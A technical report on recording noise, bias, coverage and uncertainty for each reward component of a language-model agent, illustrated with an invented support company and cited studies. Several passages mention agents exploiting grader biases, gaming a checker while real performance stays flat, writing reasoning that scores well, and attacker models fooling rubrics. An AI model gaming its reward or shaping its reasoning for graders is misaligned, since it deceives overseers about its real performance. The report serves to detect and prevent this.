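# Documenting data sources, noise and uncertainty for each component of an agent's reward

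## Reward components as measurements

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, the developer gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more likely. This report is about agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, calling tools such as a customer database and reading the results before choosing the next step. One complete attempt is called an episode.

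An agent's reward is a measurement, and it can be wrong in the ways that other measurements can. A database query, a paid rater or a second language model assesses what the agent did, and the resulting number is the reward. Developers judge finished agents with the same kind of number. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the models that score outputs for training and the metrics that score them for evaluation do the same job, and that the two mostly separate research fields that study them keep running into the same pitfalls.

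### Why designers split the reward

The simplest reward is pass or fail, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) uses a common training scheme in which the agent makes eight attempts at the same query. The scheme subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces attempts whose result is above zero. If all eight attempts fail, they all get a reward of zero, so none differs from the average and the agent learns nothing from the query, even if one attempt called the wrong tool and another called the right tool with a malformed parameter. Liu's system, an assistant for financial advisers, therefore scores format, correctness, efficiency and regulatory compliance separately.

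In customer service, a single success criterion also hides things the company cares about. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) measures six of them: dialogue quality, policy compliance, tool calling, critical business risk, hallucination (confident statements without support) and latency. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report, describes a reward that adds a process score and a speed score to the main performance score, each with an adjustable coefficient. There is some evidence that extra components help. The tool-use reward in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) has five components, and removing either the efficiency penalty or the bonus for picking the right tools lowered results by about 9 points in aggregate across three benchmarks.

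Splitting a reward into components isn't universal practice. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), describes a move from outcome-only rewards to multi-dimensional ones, but *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that most rewards for language models are still either pass/fail or a single preference score. Splitting also requires a separate instrument for each component. A component without one can't be used in training, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) puts measurement before the question of which step of an episode deserves credit.

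### An invented support agent

The company and all the numbers in this example are invented. The company runs a customer-support agent that answers tickets, and it wants to know whether a new version should replace the current one. It has six reward components, which are separately measured quantities used to calculate the agent's reward or judge its performance.

| Component (invented example) | Source | What the company records |
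|---|---|---|
| Resolved tickets | Logs | Ticket closed, no further contact within 7 days |
| Quality | Human ratings | Score from 1 to 5 on a sample of tickets |
| Policy steps followed | Model judge | Share of required steps that a language model finds in the transcript |
| Handling time | Logs | Minutes from first message to closure |
| Serious breaches | Sampled human review | Reviewer finds, for example, another customer's data in a reply |
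| Customers still active after 90 days | Account records, delayed | Customer still uses the service 90 days after the ticket |

Some measurement problems are apparent before any reward is computed. A customer who gives up in disgust leaves a closed ticket and never writes again, so the ticket is logged as a success. The 90-day figure arrives a quarter late and depends on prices and competitors as well as on support. Real teams face the same problems. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built a live support agent at the technology company T-Tech. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, they define automation as the share of conversations closed without a human operator, and they monitor repeat contacts separately because a closed conversation may not have resolved the customer's problem. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) takes its satisfaction score from a simulated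 customer, which is cheap and immediate but does not measure the satisfaction of real customers.

### True value, systematic error, random error

One equation covers all six components:

measured value = true value + systematic error + random error

A component's true value is what the best available reference method would find when measuring what the company wants the component to measure. For quality, that method might be a panel of senior support managers with unlimited time. For a given true value, random error does not depend on what the agent did. It occurs when, for example, a rater is tired or clicks the wrong box. Systematic error depends on some property of the ticket or the reply. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026), a chapter from engineering metrology (the science of measurement), also distinguishes error from uncertainty. Error is the actual difference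 between the measured and true values, which can rarely be known, and uncertainty describes how large that difference could be.

In this invented example, the true average quality over all tickets is 3.6. Raters overrate fluent prose, and the agent always writes fluently, so every rating is 0.3 too high. True quality varies between tickets with a standard deviation of 0.8, and raters' mistakes add random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The variances (squared standard deviations) add up to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00, so single ratings have a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

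The average of n ratings, each of a different ticket, varies much less than a single rating. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is 1.0/√n. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and intervals built this way contain the quantity being estimated about 95 times in 100. If the average is exactly 3.9, the interval runs from 3.51 to 4.29 with 25 ratings and from 3.86 to 3.94 with 2,500.

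The company has paid for a hundred times as many ratings, and its interval is now narrower but no longer contains the true value of 3.6. Averaging reduced the random error and the sampling error from the choice of tickets, but it did not reduce the systematic error of 0.3.

The standard error bars for language-model evaluations share this limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, models each score as a mean component plus a random component that averages zero, and builds intervals for the average of the mean component. A scorer's bias toward fluent prose is part of the mean component, so these intervals can't detect it. The formulas do correctly account for the sampling of questions and random variation between runs, but only with enough data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the normal approximation behind the 1.96 with fewer than a few hundred data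 points, so the interval from 25 ratings is less reliable than it looks.

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured values that comes from differences in true values. Here it is 0.64/1.00, or 0.64. The constant 0.3 does not enter the calculation at all, so a measure can be highly reliable and badly off. (The word has another common use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mean by it how consistently and predictably the agent behaves, which is a property of the agent and not of the measure.)

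### Putting a number on what repetition cannot show

If averaging can't reveal the 0.3, the company has to learn about it some other way, as metrologists routinely do. *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two methods of evaluating uncertainty. A Type A evaluation analyses a series of observations statistically. The standard error above is an example. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration report or expert judgement. Both produce a standard uncertainty, which is treated as a standard deviation.

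Taylor and Kuyatt warn against equating Type A with "random" and Type B with "systematic". For example, if the expert panel re-rated a few hundred tickets and the company computed how far the raters' scores exceeded the panel's on average, that would be a Type A evaluation of a systematic error. Taylor and Kuyatt also note that a Type A evaluation based on limited data may be less reliable than a well-founded Type B evaluation.

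In the invented company, no panel has met yet. The support managers believe that fluency adds between 0.1 and 0.5 points to a reply's score, and have no reason to favour any value in that range. Under the guidelines, the best estimate for such a flat range is the midpoint, and the standard uncertainty is half the width divided by √3. So the company subtracts 0.3, which lowers 3.9 to 3.6, and records an uncertainty of 0.2/√3 = 0.115 for the correction. The uncertainty calculation includes the doubt about the correction but not the bias itself, which the subtraction already accounts for.

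To combine the two, square them, add, and take the root (the root-sum-of-squares rule):

√(0.02² + 0.115²) = 0.117

Doubling the combined standard uncertainty of 0.117 gives the customary interval of about 95%, which is 3.6 ± 0.23. The managers' guess accounts for about 97% of the combined variance. Ten times as many ratings would reduce the uncertainty only from 0.117 to 0.116, so the company should next spend money on finding out what fluency is worth. Guiding such decisions is the main practical use of an uncertainty budget, the metrologists' term for the list of contributions. In Piano's worked example, the calibration of the instrument supplies about two thirds of the variance and the scatter of repeated readings only 30%. Taylor and Kuyatt add that "confidence interval" is strictly the wrong name once a Type B evaluation is included. It is more important to note which sources of error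 the interval covers than to get the name right.

This form of the rule assumes that the contributions are independent. When they share a cause, the full formula has an extra term for their covariance, the degree to which they move together. For example, if the same raters score both versions of the agent and the managers have misjudged the value of fluency by the same amount for each, the shared mistake cancels and adds no uncertainty to the difference between the versions. Treating the two errors as independent would give an uncertainty of 0.163 from this source. If the company instead summed two components that share the same misjudgement, the correct uncertainty would be 0.231. Errors can also be dependent when one log pipeline feeds several components or one model judge scores three of them. Ignoring this dependence can make an interval too wide or too narrow.

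### Ten runs of one ticket are not ten tickets

Independence also fails when a team runs the same test case repeatedly, but repetition is useful because scores can vary between runs with identical settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified, for 60,000 episodes in all. With identical settings, the success rate of a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs. The spread remained when they set the model's sampling randomness to zero. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks under hundreds of configurations and attribute about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

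The invented company tests its new version on 200 tickets, running each ticket 10 times, and 70% of the 2,000 runs end in a resolution. The textbook formula for 2,000 independent cases gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) = 1.0 percentage points and an interval of 70% ± 2.0 points.

But some tickets are easy and some are hopeless, and running a hopeless ticket ten times yields ten failures that carry little more information than one. With n tickets and T runs of each, the variance of the average is

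(variance between tickets)/n + (variance between runs of one ticket)/(nT)

The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If 60% of it comes from differences between tickets (0.126) and 40% from differences between runs of the same ticket (0.084), the variance of the average is 0.126/200 + 0.084/2,000 = 0.00067. The standard error is then 2.6 points, and the interval is 70% ± 5.1. The naive interval of ± 2.0 was too narrow by a factor of two and a half. The 2,000 runs provide as much information about tickets in general as roughly 310 tickets run once each. If the company had run 2,000 different tickets once each, the ± 2.0 would have been correct.

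The 60% is hypothetical but plausible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the source of the formula above, estimates this share (the intraclass correlation) at between 0.304 and 0.774 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. It is easy to treat repeated runs as independent, and the same paper does so elsewhere when it recommends a standard error that divides by all nT runs. Miller rules out that calculation and recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity between cases in the same group. On one reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for such calculations, cites this threefold gap as an effect of repeated sampling, but it came from different questions about a shared passage.

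Live traffic has clusters too, since one customer may open four tickets about one broken order and a single outage may produce hundreds. Stoianov and colleagues compared their agent with the existing bot on about 17,500 conversations each and reported a 17.5-point gain in automation, with an interval from 16.4 to 18.8. Treating every conversation as independent would give a somewhat narrower interval, about ± 0.9 points. Customers who wrote in more than once would widen the interval in this way.

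### Three uses of one component

How much a measurement error matters depends on how the company uses the measurement. Measurements of the T-Tech agent had three uses. The company trained the agent on a composite reward, measured its gain over the old bot in a randomised comparison, and used a ceiling on critical errors to decide whether it was acceptable.

In training, a reward component scores each episode individually, without averaging over a large sample. Suppose two replies to the same ticket differ in true quality by 0.3, and each gets one rating with a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The worse reply will score higher about 36% of the time. Over many thousands of episodes, such mistakes largely average out and mainly slow training. Systematic errors don't average out over episodes, but if every reply gains 0.3 for fluency, subtracting the group average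 removes the bonus. If only some replies gain it, training repeatedly reinforces those replies, and the agent can exploit the bias if it can learn to trigger it.

A comparison of two versions tolerates more measurement error, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. Random error also shrinks if both versions answer the same tickets and the analyst uses the difference on each ticket. By Miller's formula, this pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two sets of scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5 (the paper's own example gives a reduction of one third, which looks like an error). Errors that differ between the versions can still distort the comparison. Automation at T-Tech rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, but the new agent may have closed conversations that the old bot would have handed over unresolved. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%,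 which is some evidence against this, although customers who give up for good don't write again either. The stronger evidence is that expert reviewers found consultation errors in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions, compared with 25.9% of the bot's.

Errors that reviewers miss can cancel out when two versions are compared, but not when one version is checked against an absolute limit. T-Tech required that fewer than 5% of reviewed conversation segments contain critical errors. Stoianov and colleagues report a rate of 0.7% in a review of 722 segments, with an interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. Any critical errors the reviewers missed would make the true rate higher than reported, but the margin is wide, because they would have to miss more than two in three before the upper end of that interval reached 5%. Rabanser and colleagues also set a hard constraint, treating any deterioration in safety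 as a violation. They keep safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would still have a good average.

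## What the record of a component should contain

The record of a reward component describes what the component measures, its source, its errors, what it fails to measure and how it is used. People who use the component need a written account of its errors because the same number can be good enough for one use and too biased for another.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a template that covers part of what this record should contain. Developers already had model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a trained model, and datasheets, which do the same for a dataset. Both describe something fixed, so they soon become inaccurate if a developer keeps retraining a system on its users' reactions. The designer therefore revises a Reward Report for as long as the system runs.

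The template has six parts. System details give the operator, the dates and a contact. Optimization intent states the goal and lists both the metrics in the reward and the "oversight metrics" that the designer watches but keeps out of the reward. The institutional interface covers the people the system affects and how they can object. Implementation contains the technical detail, evaluation contains the test results, and system maintenance covers when to revisit the document.

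Under implementation, designers should explain how they measure each component of the reward, whether the method is consistent across time and data sources, under what conditions the measurements are valid, and what biases might arise. Under maintenance, they name update triggers, which are events that call for an early revision, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold. They also keep a changelog of what they changed and why, which Gilbert and colleagues regard as the key difference from other documentation.

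Gilbert and colleagues show how it might work with a hypothetical traffic controller that sends speed recommendations to self-driving cars near a freeway exit. The average reward on the real road is lower than the simulation predicted. This prompts a technical review, and the engineers lengthen the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres. The controller also delays diesel vehicles, so the team adds an oversight metric for them. Under measurement, they write that the cars use lidar, radar and cameras, and that blocked cameras or extreme weather may cause bias. They don't estimate the size of the bias, though they could have used a made-up figure in a hypothetical example.

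Gilbert and colleagues' main real-world example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users. Meta had published a paper, a model card and a logbook, and the researchers corresponded with the chatbot's designers. Even so, the entry for measurement details is blank, and a reader can't tell whether the information didn't exist or nobody filled it in.

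Some relevant numbers appear under evaluation instead. Users gave a thumbs up to about 4% of the largest model's messages and flagged about 1% as off topic, so the votes cover a small and probably unrepresentative share of messages. Paid online raters agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. These aren't error rates, since a false-reject rate is the share of truly good messages that users disliked, whereas the 79% is the share of dislikes that the raters agreed with. The 79% is also measured against the paid raters, who often gave different reasons for a dislike than users did.

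The template makes this gap easy to leave because a designer can answer all four measurement questions without giving numbers. For example, "Raters may favour fluent prose" would be a complete answer, but the invented company needs to know that the effect is about 0.3 points, give or take 0.2.

### Numbers for the error

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) supplies much of what is missing. It surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used as rewards, such as unit tests, answer-matching rules and model judges, and concludes with a list of what researchers should report. The main item is a pair of error rates. The false-accept rate is the share of bad results that a checker passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of good results that it fails.

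In the invented company, one required policy step is to confirm the customer's identity before changing an account. The model judge finds this step in 90% of the transcripts that contain it and in 20% of those that don't. Its false-reject rate is therefore 10% and its false-accept rate 20%. A reply with the step earns 0.9 on average and a reply without it earns 0.2, so the average difference in reward is

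J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

Gupta and Joshi use Youden's index, J, to describe how much of the training signal remains when a judge makes errors, provided that the errors depend only on whether the result is truly good. A perfect judge has a J of 1. Accuracy alone can hide the loss of signal. If 95% of replies contain the step the judge is checking for, a judge that passes every reply is right 95% of the time but has a J of 0.

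Each rate needs an interval because truly bad results are often scarce. If the company found only 50 replies without the step and the judge passed 10 of them, the false-accept rate is 20%, with an interval from 11% to 33%.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. Almost all published rates come from a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs the checker receives. They cite a checker whose catch rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. They also recommend computing a trusted score alongside the training reward. The invented company could have its expert panel score a small sample of episodes every week. If the reward keeps rising while the panel's scores stay flat, the agent is getting better at satisfying the checker without improving at the job.

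The list also includes the checker's exact version and configuration, and deliberate attempts to fool any model judge. The protocol is meant for research papers, so it has no entry for an owner or a delay. It is also designed for pass/fail verdicts. For minutes or a 1-to-5 score, the company would record the average error and its spread. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most tasks were mathematical, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on checkers for agents. A support agent's judge plausibly also gets worse during training, but the company would have to measure that itself.

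### Failed, unknown or crashed

Error rates cover only the episodes that received a verdict, and some never do. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own checks for office tasks such as compiling a weekly report. Each check returns a judgment and a receipt that points to the evidence. For example, if a report gives a completion rate of 92% but the source rows give 78%, the receipt shows both numbers next to the verdict "fail". The system distinguishes three outcomes that a carelessly written script would all record as zero: the check found a violation, the check ran but had too little evidence to decide, or the check crashed.

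Suppose the invented company's judge looks for the identity check in 1,000 tickets. It finds the step in 700 and reports it missing in 150. The other 150 have no verdict, because in 100 the conversation moved to the phone and the transcript breaks off, and in 50 the judge timed out. If the company counts everything except a pass as a failure, the pass rate is 70%. If it drops the tickets without a verdict, the pass rate is 700/850, or 82.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 2.6 points. With a verdict on every ticket, the pass rate could have been anywhere from 70% to 85%. The confidence interval accounts only for the sampling of tickets, not for the uncertainty from missing verdicts.

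In training, the choice also affects what the agent learns. A zero for a timeout penalises the agent for a server fault, while a default pass rewards replies long enough to time the judge out. Feng and colleagues let whoever uses the checks decide how to convert them into a single score, provided an unresolved check earns no partial credit. The company should therefore record its own conversion rule.

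Feng and colleagues report that their system raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on another. The system also revises and selects outputs, so these gains don't measure what the three-way distinction contributes by itself. The arithmetic above is a better argument for the distinction.

### A status computed from the evidence

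Someone can type "validated" into a form without having checked anything. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support, avoids this problem by using a script to label each task. Every source document has a status from a fixed list, with entries such as "primary source fetched", "snippet only" and "synthetic". The script labels a task verifiable if someone fetched the original or a mirror copy of every document, and partially verifiable otherwise. By this rule, 109 tasks are verifiable and 60 are partially verifiable.

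The invented company can compute the status of its error rates in the same way. Its script labels a component "measured" only if the record links to a calibration set for the current checker and the current agent. A calibration set consists of cases that both the checker and a trusted reference have scored. If the checker or the agent has changed since then, the label becomes "outdated". A component with only an expert's estimate, such as the managers' range for the value of fluency, is labeled "estimated", and one with no evidence is labeled "unknown".

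A computed status shows that evidence exists, but the evidence can be wrong. When Qin and colleagues audited the reference answers in their own benchmark, they found omitted requirements and a discrepancy in how one source was attributed.

The benchmark by Qin and colleagues also gives a strong reason to record exact versions. It tests rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) written by language models. An attacker model writes an answer designed to score well under the rubric, a judge model scores it, and a third model, the oracle, decides whether the answer makes claims that the evidence doesn't allow. The rubric counts as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as an honest one. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacks and the judge's scores fixed, and changed only the oracle. With Claude Opus 5 as the oracle, 33% of the rubrics counted as exploited, compared with 67%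 with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The study doesn't establish which oracle is the most accurate, so these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which model produced each one.

### The fields

The following list combines these sources with what the invented company needs for its own decisions.

| Field | What to enter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What it stands for | The true value, and the reference method that would find it | Without a true value there is no error to measure |
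| Source | Database table, rater pool or model | Components with a common source can share errors |
| Version | Checker, prompt, settings, log format | A new version can move the number while the agent stays the same |
| What the grader can read | Every input the grader receives | A grader can't check what it doesn't receive |
| Coverage | Shares of episodes with a verdict, with too little evidence and with a crash | Missing scores are seldom a random sample |
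| Delay | Time until the number first exists, and until it is final | A late number describes an older agent |
| Error rates | Both rates, or average error and spread, with interval, date and population | The rates change with the agent and the tickets |
| Blind spots | What matters to the goal and leaves no trace in the measure | No interval includes them |
| Use | Training, comparison or limit, with the weight or threshold | An error that cancels in one use can decide another |
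| Owner | A named person | Somebody has to act when a trigger occurs |
| Trigger for re-measurement | Events, and a latest date | Old error rates may no longer apply |

The first field must describe the goal independently of the scoring instructions. One task in the benchmark by Qin and colleagues requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contains no prevention trials, so no such percentage exists. A model-written rubric gave full marks on one item for "0.0%", as if the absence of trials meant a probability of zero. The judge applied the rubric as written, scoring an answer of 0.0% at 100 out of 100 and the honest answer at 36. If the record also used the rubric to define the true value, it would show no error. Gupta and Joshi also distinguish a checker's errors from badly specified criteria, and note that a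 better judge fixes only the checker's errors.

"The transcript" is rarely a sufficient entry for the grader's inputs. A judge that receives the transcript without the refund database will accept "I have issued your refund" when no refund exists. The checks that Feng and colleagues use can also inspect the delivered files and the state of the environment. The record should also list information that the grader must not have. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for an arena where people compare two computer-use agents, shows judges the task, replays of both runs and the results, but withholds the agents' names until the judge has voted. For language models, the record should also state whether the grader receives the reasoning that the agent writes before its reply. If it does, training may teach the agent to write reasoning that scores well, and human reviewers could then rely on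 that reasoning less.

Kovuru and Jannu usefully split the delay between a submitted task and an updated rating into machine latency (queueing, running the agents, recomputing the ratings) and human latency (waiting for someone to judge). An operator can guarantee a limit on the machine part but can only observe and prioritise the human part. They state the limits as percentiles because an average hides the slowest cases. For the quality ratings in the invented example, an entry might be "selected within 1 hour; rated within 2 days for half the tickets and 9 days for 95%". A company that reads the scores after two days has scores only for the half of the tickets that raters judged first.

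Kovuru and Jannu label each number in the CoArena paper as derived, simulated or illustrative, and none is a measurement of a deployed system. A component's record needs similar labels, because without them readers soon mistake a guess in a table for a measurement.

### A full record: handling time

Handling time is the easiest of the six components to measure. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Handling time (invented example) |
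|---|---|
| What it stands for | Minutes from the customer's first message to closure. Reference: an analyst reconstructs both moments from the raw server events |
| Source | Ticket log, opening and closing times |
| Version | Log format 14; closing rule of 3 March 2026 (a ticket closes automatically after 24 hours of silence) |
| What the grader can read | Two timestamps, and whether the closure was automatic. No message text |
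| Coverage | September 2026, 20,000 tickets: 18,300 with a valid time (91.5%), 1,600 closed automatically, so the true end is unknown (8%), 100 with a missing timestamp (0.5%) |
| Delay | Available 1 minute after closure; final after 7 days, because customers can reopen a ticket |
| Error rates | Log minus reference: average +0.1 minutes (interval 0.06 to 0.14), standard deviation 0.4. From 400 tickets with a valid time, current agent, September 2026. New version: unknown |
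| Blind spots | The customer's time before the first message and after closure; whether the problem is solved |
| Use | Small weight in training; comparison of versions; no limit |
| Owner | Head of support data |
| Trigger for re-measurement | New agent version, log format or closing rule; automatic closures above 10%; at the latest March 2027 |

The logged times have a standard deviation of 9 minutes across tickets, so their variance is 81, of which the log's random error contributes 0.4², or 0.16. Their reliability is (81 − 0.16)/81, or 0.998, compared with 0.64 for the quality ratings. If the company weighted components by reliability alone, handling time would get the largest weight of any it had measured.

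The blind-spot field shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose the current agent processes a return itself. The log records 11 minutes, and the customer then spends 2 minutes printing a label. The new version sends a link to the instructions and closes the ticket after 8 minutes, and the customer then spends 9 minutes following them. The log shows a saving of 3 minutes, but the customer's total time rises from 13 minutes to 17. In a trial with 18,300 valid times for each version, the interval around that saving would be about ± 0.2 minutes and would not reflect the customer's 4 extra minutes.

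The coverage entry also matters when comparing versions. The company excludes automatically closed tickets because a customer's silence would otherwise add a whole day to the handling time. If the new version causes more customers to give up, the average omits more of its worst conversations, so the record has a trigger for the share of automatic closures as well as for changes to the software.

### Keeping the record current

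One objection is that such documents go stale and nobody reads them, and the history of Reward Reports partly supports it. In the BlenderBot 3 report, Gilbert and colleagues could not give a revision schedule because Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model. Meta had not specified an update trigger either, so the researchers suggested that a public controversy might serve as one. The changelog, which they consider central to the format, records no updates to the chatbot as of January 2023.

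The Reward Reports project relied largely on volunteers. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, Lambert argues that the burden of documentation falls on the public because the companies behind the most important systems are largely unregulated, and he invites readers to contribute reports. A project workshop aimed to produce "a rich set of example RRs", but the project's home page doesn't give the number of finished reports. Its team page still describes one member as about to join another laboratory for the summer of 2021. An outdated website is weak evidence about the reports, and it can't show whether companies keep similar records internally. But outsiders depend on the developer for nearly every entry, and they can't make anyone update the entries.

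The law gives some developers a reason to keep part of this information. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics, but it does not require an interval around the stated accuracy. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Ordinary customer support is probably not a high-risk use under the act, so the invented company would be keeping its records for its own benefit.

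A team can make stale records hard to ignore by building its records into the training software. In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, the build stops if an approved task fails a consistency check. In the invented company, the training job compares the judge's current prompt and model version with the record and does not start if they differ. Scripts fill in coverage and delay from the logs every night. The owner only has to write the entries that need judgement, such as the blind spots, and arrange a new calibration set when a trigger occurs.

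Old calibration cases remain useful after such a change. Feng and colleagues keep every labelled case on which a check has agreed with the reference, and accept a repair to the check only if it still agrees on all of them. This prevents a fix for one mistake from reintroducing another. But their labels come from language models whose accuracy they did not measure, so the rule also preserves agreement with any wrong labels. The company should therefore have its expert panel label the cases that decide whether a new judge may replace the old one.

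## Logs and automatic checks

Errors in logs and automatic checks are mostly systematic. If a check rejects a correct refund amount because of a trailing full stop, it will do so on every run, so repeating the check won't reveal the mistake. These errors are easy to overlook because a timestamp involves no opinion and a program gives the same result each time it runs on the same input.

### Missing, duplicated and late events

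*Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft's applications lose logged events between the place where they happen and the table that analysts query. A phone on a weak connection may fail to send them, the operating system may close the app before it saves them, or a full local buffer may discard them. On the server, a program joins the events from one call by their identifiers and drops any event with a wrong identifier.

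The damage from missing log events depends on which events are missing. Skype once tested a new version of the screen that asks users to rate a call, and ratings rose by 8%. The new version had a bug that kept it from submitting poor ratings. After the team fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, the difference was gone.

A log can also contain duplicates. In the invented company, the chat program resends a closing event until the server confirms it, so the same ticket can appear in the table twice if a confirmation is lost. Gupchup and colleagues measure loss by numbering events in sequence, so that a missing event leaves a gap. The same numbering would expose duplicates, because a number would repeat. However, if the numbering restarts with each ticket, losing the last event leaves no gap, and the last event is usually the closing one. The company therefore also needs to compare its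 closing events with a separate list of opened tickets.

Late events look like missing ones until they arrive. Gupchup and colleagues note that most analysis systems don't tolerate delays of more than a day. The invented company counts a ticket as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within 7 days, so a resolution rate computed the morning after closure would be much too high.

### Bounds on what the missing cases could change

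In this invented example, the current agent handles 10,000 episodes. The log has no closing event for 400 of them (4%). Of the other 9,600, the agent resolved 8,160, or 85%. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.7 percentage points.

The true rate for these episodes is between 81.6% (8,160/10,000), if the agent resolved none of the 400 missing cases, and 85.6% (8,560/10,000), if it resolved all of them. That range is 4 points wide, compared with 1.4 points for the sampling interval. The recorded 85% could be too high by as much as 3.4 points, but too low by at most 0.6 points.

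The width of the range always equals the share of missing cases. With a million episodes and the same percentages, the sampling interval would shrink to ± 0.07 points, but the range would still run from 81.6% to 85.6%. (To generalise to future tickets, the company has to add sampling error at both ends, which gives about 80.8% to 86.3% for the original 10,000.)

A small follow-up helps far more. Suppose analysts pick 100 of the 400 missing cases at random, reconstruct them from server records and transcripts, and find that the agent resolved 40. The estimate for all episodes is

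0.96 × 85% + 0.04 × 40% = 83.2%

with an interval of about ± 0.8 points. This works only if the analysts can reconstruct all 100. If they leave out the difficult ones, they have a new missing-data problem inside the follow-up.

Missing cases cause even more trouble when the company compares versions. Suppose the new version also lacks closing events for 4% of 10,000 episodes and resolves 87% of the rest. Its true rate is between 83.5% and 87.5%, so the apparent gain of 2 points could be anything from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 5.9. The extremes are implausible, since they require one version to have resolved all its missing cases and the other none. But equal loss rates don't guarantee a fair comparison. Gupchup and colleagues separate the bias caused by unequal loss rates from a second part that remains even when the rates are equal. This second part arises when the lost cases differ from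 the recorded ones by different amounts in the two groups. In one Skype experiment on video quality, over 10% of the relevant events were missing from the log in both groups, and the team couldn't tell whether the change had no effect or the losses had hidden it.

### Comparing planned and observed group sizes

In a randomised experiment, the company knows in advance roughly how many cases each version should have. If it randomly assigns half the tickets to each version, the two groups in the final table should be nearly equal in size. A difference too large to be explained by chance is called a sample ratio mismatch, and it usually means that something removed more cases from one group than from the other.

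*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) is the primary study of the problem at Microsoft. It found a mismatch in about 6% of the company's experiments, according to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, which also cites a rate of about 10% for one type of experiment at LinkedIn. *Frequently Asked Questions*, on Lukas Vermeer's website about the check, notes that both firms had been removing causes of mismatch for several years, so the rate elsewhere could well be higher.

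In one of Microsoft's cases, a team at the news site MSN increased the number of rotating cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. The experiment failed the check, and the team discovered that some users had engaged with the new carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. With those users restored, engagement had gone up.

For an equal split, the test statistic is the squared difference between the group sizes divided by their sum. Suppose the invented company assigns 10,000 tickets to each version, and the final table contains 9,600 for the current version and 9,300 for the new one:

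(9,600 − 9,300)² / (9,600 + 9,300) = 4.76

A chi-square table converts this to a p-value of 0.03, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if chance were the only cause. Microsoft raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.0005, which keeps false alarms rare across many experiments. At this sample size, an alarm would require a gap of nearly 480 tickets, so this experiment passes.

The company knows how many tickets it assigned to each version, so it can compare the share each one lost. The new version lost 7% of its tickets and the current one lost 4%, a difference of 3 points with an interval of ± 0.6. The standard check is less sensitive because it allows for random variation in the assignment, which didn't occur here. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends running the check at each step between assignment and analysis. It also recommends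 comparing the share of users who get from one step to the next, which would catch this problem.

Neither comparison detects losses that are equal in both groups. Both can also miss a case that is counted but incomplete, such as a call that is in the table without its poor rating.

### When the definition changes

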